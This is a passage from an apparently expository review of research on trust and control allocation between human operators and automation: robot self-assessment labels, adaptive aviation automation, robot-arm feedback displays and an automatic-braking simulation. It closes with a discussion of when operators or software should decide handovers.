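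People took over more when the label was bad, as measured by the robot's moves minus the person's moves, divided by all moves. Teams also failed less often with accurate labels than with none, but the effect was fairly small. Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1, was about 0.15 (the paper gives 0.22, which does not match its own test result). People also abandoned more tasks when they saw a label, so some of the avoided failures were tasks that nobody finished. Giving up can be the right choice if the robot is expensive and the job can wait, but not if someone is trapped in the building.

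Accurate labels did not reliably change people's trust ratings, but this does not necessarily mean the labels failed. A good label should lower trust in a robot that is about to fail and raise it in one that is about to succeed, and these changes can cancel out in an average. People's task-by-task choices of who drives are a better test of the labels.

More worryingly, people tended to follow the labels whether or not they were accurate. Operators who once overtrusted the robot's driving may come to overtrust its self-assessment instead. The label also describes the route as the software knows it at the start, and the experimenters point out that it can quickly go out of date in longer or more complex tasks, for example if dust starts to interfere with the laser halfway through.

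The bonus payments make people's choices harder to interpret. Participants started each task with 5 points and lost 5 for failing, 3 for abandoning the task and 0.1 for each manual move. If a crossing took 30 moves, driving it entirely by hand would lose 3 points, which is also the expected loss from a robot that fails 60% of the time (0.6 × 5 = 3). Even someone certain of succeeding by hand would do better on average to let the robot drive unless it failed more often than that. The experimenters noticed that people sometimes used automatic driving despite a bad label and suggested looking for a bias towards automation, but the payments alone could explain this behaviour.

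### Explaining the automation and asking before a handover

In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues tested two features of the task handover. At the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, 24 aviators did radio, tracking, fuel and warning-light tasks at the same time, in four ten-minute blocks. Software estimated their workload from a model that scores every combination of tasks. It chose a task to automate when the estimate passed an upper limit, and one to give back when the estimate fell below a lower limit. The researchers set the automation to score 85% on tracking and about 80% on each of the other tasks.

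In the voluntary blocks, a switch changed colour to suggest the change, and the aviator decided whether to make it. In the forced blocks, the software made the change and the aviator could not undo it. Half the blocks of each kind had a transparent display, with an extra panel showing the workload estimate and the two limits. The other half had an opaque display, with only the switches.

| | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
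|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX workload (0 to 100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Understanding the current situation (0 to 1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Predicting what comes next (0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Radio task score | 47.7 | 61.7 | 40.8 | 76.7 |
| Time spent looking at the fuel task while it was automated | 18.0% | 12.4% | 33.3% | 13.6% |
| Rated trust in the system's performance (1 to 7) | 3.87 | 4.14 | 4.03 | 4.24 |

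Aviators understood the situation better when the software asked before a handover than when it forced one. One of the questions was which tasks had been automated in the previous round, which people remember more easily if they pressed the switch themselves. Still, an operator needs to know who is doing what. With voluntary handovers, aviators did slightly worse on questions about what was on the screen at that moment (0.56 against 0.64). Workload did not differ reliably between voluntary and forced handovers.

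Vogl and colleagues conclude that voluntary handovers also led to better-calibrated trust. The trust ratings hardly differed, so this conclusion rests mainly on where the aviators looked. They spent less time watching automated tasks when the handovers were voluntary, though when each task was considered separately, the difference was reliable only for the fuel task. The researchers interpret this as appropriate trust, but automation that scores 80% needs some watching, and looking away could equally be complacency. To tell the two apart, the researchers would have had to test whether aviators caught the automation's errors.

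They also conclude that transparent displays raised workload and that opaque ones are better for operational flying. The published averages give little support to this. Workload ratings were nearly the same for both displays. With the transparent display, aviators did better on the warning lights and on a measure of multitasking efficiency, and much better at predicting what would come next, but they understood the current situation less well. The analysis merged many measures into composites whose signs are arbitrary, so the researchers may have read one of them backwards. Merritt and colleagues cite research suggesting that complacency is more likely when nobody explains the aid's behaviour, which is another reason for caution about hiding the explanation.

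Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, did ask people what they preferred. Their 25 participants used joysticks to guide a robot arm that guessed which object they wanted and blended its own movement with theirs:

movement = (1 − α) × person's command + α × robot's command

The weight α rises with the robot's confidence in its guess, so the division of control keeps changing. Participants tried manual control, blended control with no explanation, and four versions that displayed or spoke the robot's guess. In each of two tasks, 22 of the 25 participants preferred a version with feedback, and at most two chose each of the other options. Because four of the six options included feedback, about 17 of the 25 would have picked one of those if they had chosen at random.

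When the job was putting groceries on shelves, 52% preferred the display that showed every candidate object and the robot's confidence in each. When it was sorting recycling from a cluttered table, 48% preferred the display that showed only the top guess. So people may want less detail as the work gets harder, even if they still want to know what the robot is doing. The experiment did not include a robot that did the whole job, so it cannot show whether explanations would change an operator's preference for one.

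### Who should decide when the allocation changes

An operator who trusts a machine too much is slow to take over from it and sees little reason to accept a suggestion to do so. This is the main argument for letting software decide. Inagaki and colleagues examined it with a simulation in which a car follows another at 100 km/h and the car in front brakes hard. The cruise control brakes gently at first and detects a second later that this is not enough. In the first design it then only alerts the driver, in the second it also brakes hard if the driver does not respond within two seconds, and in the third it alerts the driver and brakes hard at once.

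The simulated drivers became less vigilant after ten smooth slowdowns in a row, and more vigilant after one that alarmed them. The least vigilant drivers never responded to an alert. The simulation tested each design in 5,000 emergencies, each after a trip with 100 slowdowns. The table gives the number of collisions when the cars were 50 metres apart.

| Share of slowdowns that alarmed the driver | Alert only | Alert, then hard braking after 2 s | Alert and hard braking at once |
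|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 |
| 10% | 1,478 | 1,280 | 0 |
| 20% | 41 | 36 | 0 |

These collisions were very close, although the two-second wait looks almost useless here. The car in front needs 98.3 metres to stop. If nobody responds, the car behind travels 13.9 metres before the cruise control reacts, 74.5 metres under gentle braking and 61.1 metres under hard braking, a total of 149.5 metres. It therefore needs a gap of 51.2 metres but has only 50, so it would hit the stopped car at about 11 km/h. With a one-second wait, it would need a gap of only about 40 metres and would stop in time. However, Inagaki and colleagues doubt that one second is long enough for a driver to notice an alert, understand it and act.

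The zeros in the last column follow from the assumptions. Immediate hard braking needs a gap of only about 27 metres, so the driver's state makes no difference. The simulation also assumes that drivers become inattentive and that the software never brakes without good reason. It shows the value of a reliable backup for an inattentive driver, but not what happens when the software is wrong.

Inagaki was driving on expressways around Tokyo with a lane-keeping system switched on, gripping the wheel tightly to imitate a tense driver. Based on the force on the wheel, the system classified him as not actively driving and handed the steering back to him, announcing this in a voice message that he did not catch. He expected the car to steer itself round a gentle curve, but it went straight on across the lane boundary. Inagaki and colleagues conclude that software may need the authority to act in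 an emergency, but that the same authority in calm conditions can leave people surprised and unaware of what is happening.

The Tempe crash supports the first half of that conclusion, since Uber's software left emergency braking to an operator who was not looking. But braking is a safe action that needs no help from a person, whereas the search robot's operator drives better than the software when the laser is noisy. If the software forces the joypad on an operator absorbed in a second task, that person may not know where the robot is. It might be better to stop the robot without asking and then ask the operator to take over, though this would cause some delay.

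When there is time to ask, there are good reasons to let the operator decide. Most of the factory workers in Schmidbauer and colleagues' experiment preferred to divide the tasks themselves. A pilot who is responsible for a flight also has a claim to decide who is flying. And software can take control at the wrong time, as the Birmingham robot did when operators steered close to a hazard sign to read it.

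Operator control also has drawbacks. Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024) point out in *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation* that adjusting the automation is an extra task for a pilot who may already be overloaded. Operator control also does little about overtrust, because an operator who expects the robot to manage the noisy corridor will decline to take over. In the experiment with 24 aviators, the switches also prompted them to take tasks back when workload was low, but the reported measures don't show how often they agreed.

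### When operators prefer constant allocation but do better with adaptive

Only one of these experiments asked people what they preferred, and it asked about ways of controlling a robot arm.

| Remedy | What the researchers measured | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in training (Bahner and colleagues) | Checking, missed faults, wrong diagnoses accepted | Not asked |
| Robot rates its own chances (*Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*) | Task outcomes, trust ratings, who drove | Not asked, though people chose who drove |
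| Explaining and asking before a handover (Vogl and colleagues) | Workload, situation awareness, gaze, trust ratings | Not asked |
| Showing the robot's guess (Belsare and colleagues) | Coordination, trust, preference | Asked, but with no option in which the robot did everything |
| Alerts and automatic braking (Inagaki and colleagues) | Braking times and ratings; collisions in simulation | Not asked |

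If operators prefer constant allocation but perform better with adaptive allocation, a designer could start by showing them their own results with each. Feedback barely changed trust ratings in Holland and Neyedli's experiment, but that feedback covered single recommendations and did not compare two ways of working.

Such a comparison needs a lot of data. On the invented route with 20 hard segments, adaptive allocation is better by 10 points on average, but an operator who completes one route under each scheme will see it come out ahead only about 60% of the time. Constant allocation will come out ahead about 21% of the time, and the rest are ties. After five routes under each scheme, adaptive allocation will be ahead about 86% of the time. Showing operators a single pair of scores could therefore strengthen a mistaken preference. Showing them the pooled results of many operators next to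 their own, broken down by easy and hard segments, would be safer.

Letting operators try both schemes also takes time, because a preference they state on the first day may not last. The designer should ask again after some weeks, and the trial should include the conditions in which the robot performs badly.

If operators still prefer constant allocation, designers can look for a compromise that addresses their reason for preferring it. Scheduled handovers, like the ten-minute manual spell that improved monitoring in the 1996 experiment, might suit people who dislike surprises. People who find handovers tiring might keep the robot in charge and get help with monitoring it. Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, tested a system for calibrating pilots' attention while simulated autonomous agents flew the aircraft and the pilots did other combat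 tasks. The system improved task performance, lowered workload and increased trust. More trust is not an improvement if the pilots already trusted the autonomy too much, but the result suggests that designers can improve performance without changing who flies.

How far a designer should go against an operator's preference depends on who would be harmed by a mistake. If the robot is working beside an open stairwell with people below, for example, the software should stop it when the laser becomes unreliable, whichever allocation the operator prefers.
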